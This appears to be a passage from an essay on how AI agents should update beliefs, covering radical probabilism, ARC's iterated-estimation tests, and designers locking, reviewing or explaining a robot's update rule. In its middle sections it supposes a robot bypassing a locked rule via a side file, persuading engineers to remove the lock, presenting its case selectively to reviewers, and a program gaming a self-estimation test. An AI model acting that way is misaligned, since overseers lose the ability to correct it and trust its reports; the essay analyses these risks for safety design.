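Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, defends a more general view, which he takes from Richard Jeffrey. The usual betting argument for conditionalization assumes that the agent's response to each piece of evidence is known in advance, which is not always true. A person might decide today that they would treat the sight of little green men landing in the garden as a hallucination, but have no idea how they would react to a convincing proof of a famous conjecture. When the response is not known in advance, Demski allows almost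 any change of credence.

He does impose conditions on the whole series of changes:

- The agent's credences must meet the martingale condition.
- Its credences must eventually settle down. The robot that switched for ever between two false theories about red crates breaks this condition, although it conditionalizes perfectly.
- Claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 should turn out true about 80% of the time.

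The agent defers to its later credences only if they come from a process it considers sound. Demski contrasts thinking harder about a question with taking a psychedelic pill that rearranges one's beliefs.

On this view, the robot that listens to pumps can trust a rule nobody has written down, because it can't predict its credence before it hears the recording, and it can check its average credence against the actual failure rate. The unicorn robot can't defend its habit this way, because once it has noticed the habit, it knows exactly what it will do after heads.

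The robot can still learn from the habit without knowing what the designers knew. Demski recommends virtual evidence, in which the agent decides how strongly something counts for or against a claim and multiplies the claim's odds accordingly. Lowering the probability of unicorns from 0.10 to 0.05 means multiplying the odds by 9/19. If the robot later finds hoofprints that favour unicorns by 4 to 1, and they have no connection with whatever the designers knew, it multiplies the odds by 4 and reaches a probability of about 0.17, the same result it would get by making the two updates in the opposite order.

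The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to find a similar condition for programs that estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments. Its principle of unpredictable errors requires that a program be unable to predict the direction of its own mistakes. For example, a program might estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Before it calculates any of the digits, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The program should then predict that its estimate will still be 90.5 after it calculates the digit for 102, although that digit is actually 4 and will bring the estimate back to 90.

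ARC calls this requirement iterated estimation, and found that a program could cheat by recognising any question about its own later estimates and repeating its present estimate. A designer who asks a robot what it expects to believe later should worry about the same trick. The unicorn robot could answer "0.05" because its maker had hard-coded that answer, even though its later credences averaged 0.025.

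ARC tried an external test of a program's estimates. To pass, the program's errors must average out over a specified collection of problems and must not be correlated with the simpler estimates it had available. But calculating how to combine simple estimates to pass the test can be intractable. In another case, the test favoured a method that could give a negative estimate for a quantity that can't be negative. ARC rejected this version, left open what the right formulation would be, and mostly moved on to a different approach.

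### Locking the rule

A designer who doesn't want the robot to delete the rule can store it in memory the robot can't edit. One reason to do so is that an agent that controls its own learning may edit away its ability to learn from correction, as *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues. If the coffee robot rewrote its rule to ignore its owner's pushes, the owner couldn't reverse the change by pushing harder.

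The robot must also be unable to change the lock. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) discuss this problem for any check on an agent's edits. If the agent can edit the check, the check needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. They suggest making the check unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent or adding a further check, but say they haven't fully solved the problem.

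Locking the robot's rule doesn't make the robot agree with it. The robot could still write the credences it prefers in another file and act on those, or try to persuade an engineer to remove the lock.

The greater drawback is that the robot keeps the rule when conditions change. Suppose the rule gains the unicorn robot 6.5 points each time the coin lands heads, and after two years its owner moves it to the place where unicorns are common and the rule loses it 12.5 points each time. If the coin lands heads as often as before, the robot will take just over a year to lose everything it gained, and it can't stop the losses even if it can see what is happening.

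The designers could give the rule an expiry date or make it apply only in the original building, but they would then have to know which changes matter. If a circus moved in next door, for example, the rule would be wrong even though the robot was still in the original building.

### Letting the robot propose changes

The designers could let the robot suggest edits to the rule and have people decide, instead of locking it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one part proposes updates, another selects at most one using a measure of usefulness and evidence that the change is safe, and a third commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the selected update.

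The unicorn robot would propose switching to conditionalization and report the gain it expects. It would calculate that gain correctly from its prior, but the designers expect the switch to do harm, so the reviewers need results that don't depend on that prior.

An agent that can rewrite itself also has to allow for luck when it picks an update rule. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent choosing among many rules can overfit its choice, even if each rule is valid. Suppose a robot tries 100 rules on the same 50 cases, and every rule has a true error rate of 20%. If the rules' errors are independent, there is about an 84% chance that at least one rule makes four errors or fewer, an apparent error rate of 8% or less.

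Their remedy is to accept an edit only if it reduces the error on separate test data by more than a set margin, and to keep the whole range of predictors the agent could reach by editing within a fixed limit of complexity. Under their assumptions, each accepted edit then very probably brings a real improvement of at least a chosen size. A robot that starts with an error rate of 30%, could at best reach 10%, and must improve by at least two percentage points each time can make at most ten edits.

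The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* needed a check like this. It wrote many edits and kept one. One night, it completed more tasks in its own small tests after an edit, but a run on held-out tasks didn't confirm the gain. The check took 256 extra tasks a night, which is little extra work for an agent that can rerun tasks in its environment.

Tests are less conclusive when the important cases are rare. Suppose reviewers compare the unicorn rule with conditionalization on 100 past cases in which the coin landed heads and someone later found out whether there were unicorns. The rule scores better if there were unicorns in seven or fewer of the cases. If the true rate of unicorns in such cases is 1%, the reviewers will almost certainly keep the rule, as they should. If it is 10%, the rule does harm, but they will still keep it about 21% of the time.

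Past performance doesn't guarantee that an edit will keep working, either. Wang and colleagues assume that all the data come from one fixed distribution. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes in its main setting that users' tasks don't depend on the agent, and treats changing tasks separately. A robot whose mistakes make people stop giving it difficult jobs would violate that assumption.

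Review also takes people's time. If the robot proposes 200 edits a week and each takes half an hour to assess, the reviewers have 100 hours of work a week. They may be tempted to approve edits to rules they don't understand, including those whose value nobody managed to write down.

The robot may also care what the reviewers decide. If it expects to be less accurate whenever they refuse, it has a reason to present its case selectively. Ideally, according to Demski and colleagues, an AI system would trust the humans and so have no wish to encourage, prevent or manipulate their attempts to modify it, but their theorems don't yet show how to build such a system.

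### Telling the robot why

The designers could also explain the rule. If they tell the unicorn robot that they have credence 0.01 in unicorns, and it believes them and has no further evidence, it can adopt that credence and conditionalize. It then does better than it did under the rule, and it no longer has a reason to resent the lock or mislead the reviewers.

The designers have to remove the rule when they explain it, or the robot may count the same information twice. Suppose the designers have credence 0.05 in unicorns, and the robot adopts it. Before the toss, its credence in "heads and unicorns" is then 0.025. If the robot still has a rule that leaves this credence unchanged after heads, the credence will stay at 0.025, even though both the robot and its designers think it should be 0.05.

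The robot also needs a way to know that an explanation is genuine, since anyone who could forge a message from the designers could change its beliefs about anything. A reliable record of its origins would help it detect both forgeries and damage. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski imagines a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers can't prevent this, but they can set up its credences so that it repairs itself when it finds evidence of a hit, as long as the damage isn't too great. If the same robot were told that its designers wrote a rule on purpose, it could keep the rule or learn from it.

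Sometimes the designers can't give a reason for the rule. The mechanic doesn't know what they hear in a failing pump, and the engineers who train a network may know only that it outperformed a conditionalizer on 10,000 test cases. If they tell the robot this, it should take the rule more seriously. But it still won't know which facts about the world the rule depends on, so it won't know when those facts have changed.
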